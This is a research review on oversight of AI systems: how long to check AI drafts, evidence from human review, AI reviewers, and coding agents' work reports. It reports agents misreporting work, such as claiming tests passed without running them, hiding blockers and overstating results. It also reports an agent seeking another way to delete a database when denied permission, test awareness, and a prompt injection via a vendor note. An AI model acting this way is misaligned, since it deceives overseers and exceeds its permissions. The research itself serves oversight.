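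A standard of 95% confidence is arguably too strict for a company that cares only about average cost. But even if the company started by treating every error rate from zero to 100% as equally likely, it would still need about 2,000 error-free drafts, which would take 40 years, to bring its expected error rate down to 0.05%.

The drafts also need an error rate well below break-even to have a good chance of passing. At a true error rate of 5%, which is good enough to skip the check on $4,000 errors, the chance of 53 clean drafts in a row is only 7%. To have an even chance of 6,000 clean drafts, the system's error rate could be no higher than about one in 8,700. So under the expected-gain approach, a company can't stop reviewing large, rare deals early, even if it has never found a mistake in one.

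### When the approver's costs differ from the company's

Lijo's formula adds up all the costs, whoever bears them, but the director spends her own hours on checking while the company bears most of the loss from an error. If she expects to bear 1% of that loss through her bonus and reputation, a $400,000 error costs her $4,000, and checking is not worth her time. If she expected to bear 10%, she would stop after 2.3 hours, half the time that would be best for the company.

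Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study this gap in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, using a model where a worker chooses whether to do a task alone or give it to an AI, and how hard to check the AI's output. The worker weighs success against effort. The institution gains more from success and loses more from failure than the worker does, and it gives less weight to the worker's effort. The worker's payoff changes at a constant rate with the share of the task handed over, so the best choice is to hand over everything or nothing. A tiny difference in skill can therefore switch the worker from one to the other.

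In the worked example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks alone and the AI succeeds at 65%. The worker is unbiased and knows exactly how good the AI is. Suppose the worker's efficiency is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formulas imply that with a checking skill just below 0.25, on a similar scale, this worker does the job alone. With a skill just above 0.25, the worker gives every task to the AI, catches about 22% of its errors and succeeds at about 71% of tasks, so the slightly better checker delivers worse work. The switch halves the worker's effort, which makes up for the extra failures from the worker's point of view. But the value to the institution drops from 7.1 to 6.2, below the 6.4 it requires.

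A better AI can lower workers' success rate in the same way. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, workers with an efficiency between 0.72 and 0.86 who are very poor at checking stop doing the work themselves and pass on the AI's output unchecked. Their success rate then falls from 75% to 70%.

Huang and colleagues also fitted their model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The two-case difference could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration of how to apply the model, not as a test of it.

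In the model, a modest reward for checking leads more workers to check and narrows the range of skill levels at which the institution loses out. But the company has to be able to observe the checking, and the spacecraft experiment showed that records of opened files are a poor measure of it. A reward based on those records could pay people for opening files without checking them. For the supplier's contract, it may be cheaper to assign the check to someone whose job is to find errors and who gains nothing from signing quickly.

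The sudden switches depend on the assumption that each additional share of the task that a worker delegates changes their payoff by the same amount. When Huang and colleagues instead penalized each additional share more than the last, some workers delegated only part of the task and the change became gradual. Workers still delegated more than was good for the institution, and overestimating the AI made this worse.

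### Testing the assumptions

Lijo's number of escaped errors stays steady only if a patient reviewer would eventually find every error. Suppose instead that one error in ten, such as an omitted termination clause, is invisible at the chosen depth of review. At a 5% error rate, 0.55% of drafts would then go out with an error, and nearly all of those errors would be invisible. If better drafts cut the error rate to 0.5%, only about 0.1% would go out with an error.

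Spending more hours at the same depth would not find the invisible errors, but an independent analysis might. If each invisible error costs $400,000, these errors cost the company an average of $2,000 per contract, which is less than the $8,000 price of the analysis. The analysis would start to pay for itself if each error cost about $1.6 million. This is a better reason to reserve independent analysis for the largest deals than their size alone.

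Lijo also tried detection curves in which errors become steadily easier or harder to find as the search goes on. The logarithmic rule for checking time did not hold for these curves. But Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, believing the error rate is lower never makes it worthwhile to check for longer, so over-trust can never reduce the number of escaped errors.

The model assumes that each draft contains at most one error. If a draft can contain several unrelated errors that are equally hard to find, *q* can be replaced by the expected number of errors. Errors shared by many drafts are a bigger problem. The outdated price list cost the company only $200 per order. If repairing an order takes two hours of work, at a cost of $400, the formula never recommends checking an order, even though correcting the list once would fix them all. Like fixed tiers, the formula therefore needs to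 be combined with checks on a random sample of drafts.

The director can choose a checking time even if she is unsure of the error rate. If she thinks that 0.5% and 9.5% are equally likely, the best fixed checking time is the one for the average, 5%. She shouldn't plan for the lower figure just because the system has looked good so far. A rough estimate of the loss is also good enough for large contracts, since doubling the loss adds only 42 minutes of checking. The search time κ matters more. If finding an error takes four hours on average instead of one, the best checking time rises from 4.6 hours to about 13, and reviewers miss four times as many errors. Reviewers rarely learn what they missed, so they are likely to guess κ badly unless somebody plants errors and times how long reviewers take to find them.

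The formulas also treat a loss of $40 million as exactly 100 times as bad as a loss of $400,000. A company that would go bankrupt from the larger loss should count it as more than 100 times as bad. If the company counts a $400,000 error as ten times its cash value, the best checking time rises to 6.9 hours and the break-even rate falls to 0.005%. At stakes like these, almost any realistic error rate justifies hours of checking, and a fixed tier would lead to much the same decision with less arithmetic.

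The weakest assumption is that nobody is trying to get an error past the reviewer. A supplier who wants to keep the indexation clause can put it where the director will look last, which raises κ. Suppliers may also learn that the company no longer reads contracts below a certain value. The error rate would then rise because the checking stopped, and clean audits from before the change could not rule that out.

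When facing an opponent, the company has to check some contracts at random, even where the break-even formula recommends no checks. Suppose a hidden clause earns the supplier $400,000 if it goes unnoticed and loses it $2 million in future business if the company finds it. If a thorough check always finds the clause, randomly checking slightly more than one contract in six makes hiding it unprofitable.

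## The case against relying on people to inspect each output

Fixed tiers and break-even calculations both depend on the approver actually spending the 4.6 hours on the contract, and still doing so on the fiftieth contract. Critics of human oversight doubt that many people will do this, whatever depth of checking the policy requires. Some want the institution to take on the work instead, by testing an AI system before using it, limiting what staff may delegate to it and auditing its work afterwards. Others want a second AI system to read the underlying data and send only the doubtful points to a person.

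### What oversight policies assume

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. These policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and most of the research Green reviewed suggests that it doesn't. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

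Green's explanation is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction. This applies less well to the supplier's contract, because the director can open the file and read the indexation clause, whereas a judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Green's evidence is therefore strong against having people review forecasts, but weaker against having them check a draft's facts in documents.

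Under Green's proposal, people could still oversee algorithms, but an agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, addressing whether the decision needs human discretion and whether the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show through experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can do this. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, decides whether city departments may use surveillance technology. Before relying on its purchasing staff's signatures, the director's company could run a similar test by hiding clauses in old contracts and seeing whether the staff find them.

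### Limits and audits for AI agents

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, makes a similar case about AI agents. He told The Register that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then "an okay job", and soon a poor one, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* (2026). He compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. This is an engineer's experience, not a measurement, but researchers have measured reduced vigilance among people who work with automated systems.

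Amazon gives each agent its own identity, so that the log shows which agent acted and on whose behalf. It also bans some destructive actions, caps each agent's privileges and narrows them further for each task. Brandwine said that an agent told to upgrade a database may decide to delete and rebuild it, and that an agent without permission to delete looks for another way to do so. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service helped more than withholding permission. Limits on delegation therefore need testing too.

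Amazon sells AI agents, so it gains if customers stop waiting for human approval, as Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*. The advice from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is also more moderate than that headline. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, but still recommends human approval for high-risk actions. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon added reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents that internal documents linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. In practice, Amazon's position looks much like tiered review, with more checking when the stakes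 are higher.

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi agree that people oversee agents badly, but argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that institutions can't make up for this with testing alone. Agents choose their own steps, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and most organisations lack the resources to test long sequences thoroughly. Mitchell and her colleagues want employers and developers to support reviewers better. They also warn that careless approval could make later drafts worse. If a developer trains on approvals as a sign of success, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. They do not report a case of this. To catch agents that misreport their work, they recommend audits that compare an agent's account with the raw action log.

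Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, watched researchers in a computational biology laboratory test AI agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. Instead it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the fault only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

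Even an approver who knew the correct figure would have accepted this result. An expert who examined the agent's work found the problem, which supports deep review. But the researchers could spend time on this because they were testing the agent, and one such finding can change how a laboratory uses an agent on every later analysis.

Action logs can be too long to read each time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents worked together to find which two US presidential birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. To answer this one question, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations adopt an agent only if they are guaranteed access to logs and the right to an independent assessment, because a vendor may not cooperate after something has gone wrong.

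### Blame without control

A reviewer who can't prevent a mistake may still take the blame for it. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In their account, reviewers can step in usefully only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and have some control over it. Many agents let reviewers pause them but give little help in deciding when to do so.

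Green's example is the first known wrongful arrest in the United States based on a faulty facial recognition match. The three companies behind the Detroit police's system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief said the technology had not failed and called the investigation "horrible", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so officers would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches to avoid mistakes. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but puts more of the responsibility on the people who chose to buy and use the system.

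The case is good evidence that blame can fall on the reviewer. It is weaker evidence that human review fails to reduce harm, because officers who received so many wrong matches must have discarded most of them, and the arrests avoided that way go unreported.

Suppose the director's company gives her three minutes for each contract. If finding an error takes an hour on average, she will find about 5% of the errors and approve the rest. Her signature may also do harm if it reassures the board enough to let the AI system handle larger deals. Green calls this a false sense of security, and it is the main reason a nominal review can be worse than none. A board that knew nobody was checking might limit the size of the contracts.

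### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer can read the whole contract file every time without getting bored, and it costs very little. Combining its judgment with a person's is harder. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for faults in other models' work, did better than individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

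Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had more success by dividing the work between people and an AI. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and had it rate 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers as accurate or not. It rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid ratings that agreed with the most common one. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several online workers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using the workers' ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

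Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the workers also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found. When they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence as well, they relied too much on the AI. This suggests that an AI reviewer should show the director the pricing clause and let her decide what it means. The benefit may not last, though, because the evidence alone stopped helping as workers gained practice.

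More than half of the fact-checker's mistakes, about 125 of 236, were in the sentences it was confident about. No one would have reviewed those, so even perfect reviewers could have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best on these same sentences, which probably makes the result look a little better than it should.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that combining human and AI judgments raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, which left little to gain from combining them.

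*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested 416 people on 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans for AI agents. The researchers chose tasks that AI models often get wrong. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 ways of choosing between people and AI, mostly based on how confident each was. On average, these were 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using the better of the two alone.

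Help from an AI also made people less likely to correct it. People working alone were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong, but on only 20.6% when they first saw three possible answers from the model, in random order and each with a short argument. Another method, in which Gemini split the task into parts and filled in those it was sure of, had a similar effect. People recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with the three answers and 84.9% with the divided task. Both methods helped on items that the AI got right, so average accuracy hardly changed and would not have revealed the problem. The participants were online workers and the comparison was observational, so the exact figures may not carry over to purchasing directors.

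### An experiment on company filings

Lijo tested what happens when AI reviewers have wrong information about the drafts they are checking. The experiment had 540 sessions and no human participants. Each draft was a short brief giving three companies' revenue, net income and operating margin for the quarter ending 30 June 2026. The companies filed their accounts after the developers collected the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the figures. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts, for example by swapping digits or using another company's number, and a program checked every finished brief against the filings.

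The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything in the brief. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each error that reached the client as ten hours. With those figures, the full 27-minute check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it mostly checked either everything or nothing. At a rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three reviews out of four. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or more it always did. When a draft contained a planted error, the reviewer always found it if allowed all nine lookups, but only 32% of the time if allowed one.

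In the main test, 12 of 40 drafts (30%) contained a wrong figure. A reviewer that knew this rate checked every draft and let no errors through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups on 29 of the 40 drafts. Nine of the 12 errors got through, so 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average loss of 135 minutes. Warning the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified only reduced the number of missed errors from nine to seven. In 26 of those 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

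The reviewer accepted 16 wrong figures, all without looking at the relevant line, much as Skitka's participants mostly failed to look at their gauges. But skipping the check was sensible given what the reviewer had been told. At an error rate of 3%, a full check would take 27 minutes and prevent an average loss of only 18 minutes.

A company can easily avoid this particular failure. The three-minute figure for checking came from the instructions, and the whole experiment would have cost $9.27 at list prices, or less than two cents a session. At that price, the company can tell an AI reviewer to check every line, without telling it how reliable the drafts are.

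Lijo also had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, write 140 briefs, planted no errors in them, and found no mistakes. Sonnet checked every line of 20 of these briefs and had nothing to correct. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. If the 140 briefs count as independent, the error rate was below 2.1% with 95% confidence. That is under the 4.5% at which checking became worthwhile, so the company could have skipped the review. But the briefs covered only 20 sets of filings, so they are weaker evidence than 140 unrelated briefs would be.

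The experiment tested one reviewing model on one simple kind of document. Lijo fixed the design and analysis before the main run but did not register them externally. Every planted error was a wrong number in a known place. Checking the figures in the director's summary would not reveal the indexation clause. She would have to ask the AI reviewer to read the contract itself and list every term that could change what the company pays.

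### Decisions without a track record

Past performance is weak evidence about a decision that a company makes only once. Testing is easiest for routine work like the financial briefs, where 67 clean drafts would have been enough to justify skipping the review, compared with about 6,000 if an error would cost $400,000.

The company can test the reviewer with far fewer cases, because it can plant the errors itself. Suppose the company hides costly clauses in 59 old contracts, and an AI reviewer that sees only the contract and a summary finds all of them. A reviewer that caught only 95% of such clauses would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 59. If 5% of new drafts contain an error and the AI reviewer catches 95% of those, 0.25% of drafts will still have one when they reach the director. Because the possible loss is so large, by Lijo's formula she should still spend about 1.6 hours on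 each contract, down from 4.6, and the total expected cost falls from about $1,140 to $540.

This works only if the planted clauses are as hard to find as real ones, and Lijo warns that planted errors can make a reviewer look too good. It also requires old contracts that resemble the new one. If the company is buying a competitor for the first time, it won't have any, and an independent analysis by people is still the safer choice.

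### Shared blind spots

Two AI models may make the same mistake, especially if they learned from similar data. Shi and colleagues measured how much errors overlap, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means both are wrong on exactly the same items. The overlap was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between people and a model. Lijo's experiment can't settle the matter, because Lijo planted the errors instead of using ones the drafting model made.

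People are only modestly better than another model as a second check. On Shi and colleagues' held-out test items, Sonnet and Gemini were both wrong about 25% of the time, while people and a model were both wrong 21% to 22% of the time. These tasks were hard. On something easier, such as a plain contract term, two models may well agree more often because both are right.

What the second model reads probably matters more than who built it. A reviewer that opened the original sources might have caught the invented claim that Hirsch and colleagues traced from agent to agent. A company can also have a person closely review a random sample of the contracts that both models passed. Of these measures, only this one could reveal a kind of error that both models miss, and it requires the company to keep some people who can still do the work unaided. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest in *AI Agents Push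 Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers regularly do the task without AI to keep up their skills.

### Who answers for the decision

Brandwine argues that the person who deployed an agent is responsible for whatever it does, even if nobody inspects its output. That includes an outage caused by a script that the agent wrote and ran. Similarly, the chief executive of a listed US company certifies its accounts without looking at every invoice, but is responsible for having controls that make the accounts reliable. On this view, the executive who decided that an AI system could draft $40 million contracts should answer for the indexation clause, and the director should answer only for the checks that she had the time and authority to make.

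That arrangement suits a company that bears its own losses, but it does much less for someone like the wrongly refused tenant in Colorado's draft rules. She needs someone who can look at her evidence and change the decision, not just an executive who answers for the software's overall error rate.

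## How much of the underlying work a summary reports

When the director reviews the supplier's contract, she starts with the summary, which can mislead her in three ways. It may omit the indexation clause. It may misstate the terms, for instance by saying the price is fixed for three years. Or it may drop a qualification, for instance by calling the price "below market" when the analysis found it to be below market at today's index level. She can check a misstatement against the contract. A dropped qualification is harder to catch because the sources partly support the claim, and an omission leaves her no claim to check.

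The best measurements are of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software), because researchers can compare the agents' reports with their action logs.

### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, made this comparison for 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' real work with coding agents. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, which are single steps such as opening a file, editing it or running a test. A language model split each agent's final report into separate claims. Simple rules matched a claim to the log if it named a file or a command, and a model placed most of the others. The measure of omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matched:

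omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all actions in the log)

Across the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a usable report, the reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions and left out the other 90.6%.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's second measure was recoverability. They gave a language model only the report and had it list the actions the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and executing. They then scored the list against the log from 0 to 1, deducting for both wrong and missing actions. The average score was 0.20, so they state that a reader recovers about a fifth of the log, although no human readers took part.

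Both figures depend heavily on the lengths of the session and the report. The median session had 59 actions, the median report contained four claims, and each claim could match only one action. Four accurate claims would therefore cover 7% of the log, and a reader who listed four actions, all correctly, would score only 0.13.

A summary has to omit things, so a high omission rate is not a fault in itself. A developer rarely needs to know every file an agent opened. An omission is material if knowing the fact could change the decision, which is close to the test auditors apply to misstatements. One unreported test failure can matter more than 50 unreported file openings, although each counts as one action in the omission rate. The most dangerous omissions are of facts that contradict what a reader would otherwise assume. For example, a director who sees a price and no conditions will assume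 the price is fixed.

Thin reports are also nearly useless as a warning, because they are normal whether or not the work went well. Their rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### Omissions that a supervisor would care about

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring material omissions. The researchers gave an agent four successive instructions for each of 37 known faults in open-source software: investigate, fix, test, and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a language model used the full record to write questions about failures, decisions, risks and progress, leaving out facts it rated as trivial. A model then answered the same 4,799 questions from different parts of the record.

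| What the reader saw | Average score on the questions |
|---|---|
| The instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed on the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The agent itself scored 93.6% when asked directly, so it could usually supply information missing from its reports, but a supervisor would have to know what to ask.

The gap remained even when the agent succeeded. In 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the fault, a reader of its reports scored 57.1% at the end and a reader of the full record scored 91.9%, even though the agent had just been told to assess the remaining risk. The gap was similar on 125 questions that two models independently judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions, with scores of 55.3% and 91.4%. In one task, the agent noticed that, on some websites, changing a password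 could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. Nobody could have learned this from its progress reports.

Reports often mentioned a fact without giving enough detail to be useful. Two people examined 195 facts that readers of the reports had failed to recover. After weighting, one judged that 55% of the missing information had been mentioned in too little detail and 42% had not been mentioned at all. The other put the figures at 59% and 34%. Adding a bare mention to a report made no measurable difference, while adding the evidence raised scores by about 19 points. If a summary covered the indexation clause only by saying "Standard price adjustment terms apply", the director would not learn which index applies or that the clause will cost $400,000.

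Reports can also be improved without making them longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote them at roughly their original total length, scores rose from 67.2% to 75.5% on the stages tested.

Models wrote the questions, answered them and did most of the grading, which may favour exact details that a supervisor could do without. The 37 tasks also included too few difficult ones. But when a different company's model used its own questions on the same 37 sessions, the gap between the reports and the full record was 39.8 points, compared with 40.7 in the main measurement.

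Newer models do not necessarily report more of their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes two models that did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

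An obstacle of this kind nearly always matters to the decision. If the AI system could not open the supplier's pricing schedule and drafted a recommendation anyway, the director would want to know that first. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so some of them are easy to prevent. The tests may still understate the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and OpenAI saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested.

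Some details disappear before the agent writes its report. During long sessions, coding agents condense their earlier work to free up memory. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged that each condensation can drop the reason a fix failed, and it now lets the model keep separate notes in Codex.

### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

An agent usually announces what it intends to do, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether its report followed that plan or the work. They reduced plan, log and report to sequences of the six action types and compared the order of the steps:

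drift = (share of the report's steps found in order in the plan) − (share found in order in the log)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports all three steps. All three reported steps are in the plan but only two are in the log, so the drift is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A negative value means that the report is closer to the log than to the plan.

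In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero on a scale from −1 to 1, and 38.7% of sessions had positive drift. Drift rose as the work departed from the plan. Its fitted value was 0.77 higher in sessions where the agent carried out none of the planned steps than in sessions where it carried out all of them in order. Adjusting for the lengths of the three records barely changed this difference.

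Part of that increase follows from how drift is calculated. If an agent completes every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, and drift must be zero or negative. In the sessions that strayed furthest, the calculation doesn't require drift to be positive, but reports still resembled the abandoned plan more than the work, so those sessions are better evidence. The measure is coarse, with six action types and four claims per report, and it can't be used to determine why drift occurs.

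A system might therefore plan to read the whole contract file, read only the price schedule, and still describe a full review. The director can't take a report that closely matches the plan as proof that the system did the work.

### False and overstated claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims. They used a model to check the claims in the reports against the log, and it labelled 35.3% as unsupported. They then checked 99 of the claims by hand, without first seeing the model's labels, and agreed with the model on only 55. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.185 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model had labelled 66 of the 99 claims as supported and the human coder only 36, so the model missed many unsupported claims. In one case, the agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them.

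They therefore treat the 35.3% as a lower bound and draw no conclusion from it. The hand-coded figures can't replace it, because the 99 claims were not a simple random sample. The same model also helped match claims to actions, but matching too many would make reports look more complete than they are, so the finding of one action in eleven still holds.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reliable count, because people did the checking. One researcher compared each of 435 reports from the same SWE-chat collection with the conversation and log that preceded it, and another verified the result. In 162 reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. They did not count a claim merely because the agent had not tested it.

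Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that an agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, 13% misreported an action, a number or a test result, and 8% credited real work to the wrong place. In one of the last group, an agent announced that a repair was "deployed and healthy" although the health check belonged to the previous version. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, so kinds that are harder to notice are probably more common than the percentages suggest.

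Many of the overstatements left out a qualification. One agent tested a software plugin alone, with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin "should start normally", but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. In another session, according to an assessment that the main agent had delegated, an audio stream might not be receiving any sound. In the final report, this became a statement that the stream "doesn't carry audio data", although nothing had happened in between to settle the question.

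### Summaries of documents

These percentages should not be applied to contracts or medical records. A coding session has a log of every step, but a contract has no list of the facts that a summary should contain. Someone has to decide which clauses matter before counting the missing ones, and the omission rate depends on that decision. In medicine, *MED-OMIT* (2025) approached this by linking the facts missing from a summary to simulated decisions, as Xu and colleagues describe.

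Hirsch and colleagues examined research reports, which are closer to the director's problem. In those reports, errors were much rarer in extracts from a single document than in sentences that combined several documents. If the same is true of contracts, she can have more confidence in a summary of one clause than in a comparison of the offer with the rest of the market. But an accurate extract can still come from the wrong clause, and those error rates don't count facts that the system never extracted.

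### What a reader can catch without the data

A careful reader can catch a summary that contradicts itself or something the reader already knows. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection added four tasks to a list of six and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. When the user questioned this, the agent recounted and found ten. The director could also notice that three annual payments don't add up to the stated total, or that the summary doesn't mention termination even though every such contract she has signed had a termination clause. Her experience helps less with unusual terms than with standard ones.

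A wrong conclusion is much harder to catch when the evidence given for it is real. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place. The user found out by looking outside the report, where the original request still showed conflicts.

A machine with access to the records can detect many such claims. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the log, guided by their list of typical errors. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found only 60% when the researchers just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. These results don't show whether people do better with the data in front of them. The checker would also miss anything the report never mentions.

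None of these studies measures how often an omission changes a person's decision. Xu and colleagues tested this with a language model as the supervisor. The model's next instruction changed 18.9 percentage points more often (95% interval 10.2 to 28.0) when it was given a fact missing from the reports than when it was given a fact it already had. The evidence that the new instruction used the new fact was weaker.

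The same design with human approvers would settle the question. Purchasing staff would decide on real recommendations from the summary alone, then see a fact from the contract file and be allowed to change their decision. Half of them, chosen at random, would see a fact the summary had left out, and the rest would see one it already contained, because any reminder may prompt second thoughts. The researchers would have to choose the omitted facts at random, since picking alarming ones would exaggerate the effect. If 5% of approvers changed their decision after a familiar fact and 10% after a new one, about 430 decisions in each group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

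## Whether reviewers catch more errors when they see the underlying data

The experiments closest to this question give people different amounts of evidence about an AI system's work and count the errors they catch. More evidence helped a great deal in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

### Four versions of an approval screen

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests what people need to see before they approve an AI agent's next action. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file's name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't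 know how the agent made the file.

Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. Each person used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete log of the agent's steps in order.

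The fourth screen followed four design principles:

1. Repeat the user's restriction word for word.
2. Show the exact action that will run, taken from an automatic record instead of the agent's description.
3. State the combined consequence of the action and the earlier steps, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor.
4. Link every claim to the logged events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

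This screen contained no facts that were absent from the third, and it did not tell reviewers whether the action broke a rule.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
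| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description. Each person made several decisions, so the 960 decisions carry less information than 960 independent ones. Even if they carried only half as much, the 95% interval for this gap would run from about 5 to 40 points. The share of all requests that reviewers judged correctly also rose, from 68.3% to 77.5%, so they were not simply refusing more of everything.

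The benefit of reorganising the facts is much less certain. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the fourth screen and 39 of 120 with the full log. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so there may be no effect. Participants decided about five seconds faster with the fourth screen. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen.

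The small loss of legitimate approvals could matter in practice, because most real requests are legitimate. Suppose that one request in 100 is unsafe and that people behave as they did in the study. Among 10,000 requests, reviewers who saw the full log would approve about 22 fewer unsafe requests than reviewers who saw the short description, but they would wrongly refuse about 410 more legitimate ones. The second figure rests on a difference of only five requests in 120, so the true increase could be zero. People may also become careless when unsafe requests are rare, which Hossain and colleagues expect to be the main risk in real use. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers from social media and did not register their analysis in advance.

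### When the evidence is the agent's own account

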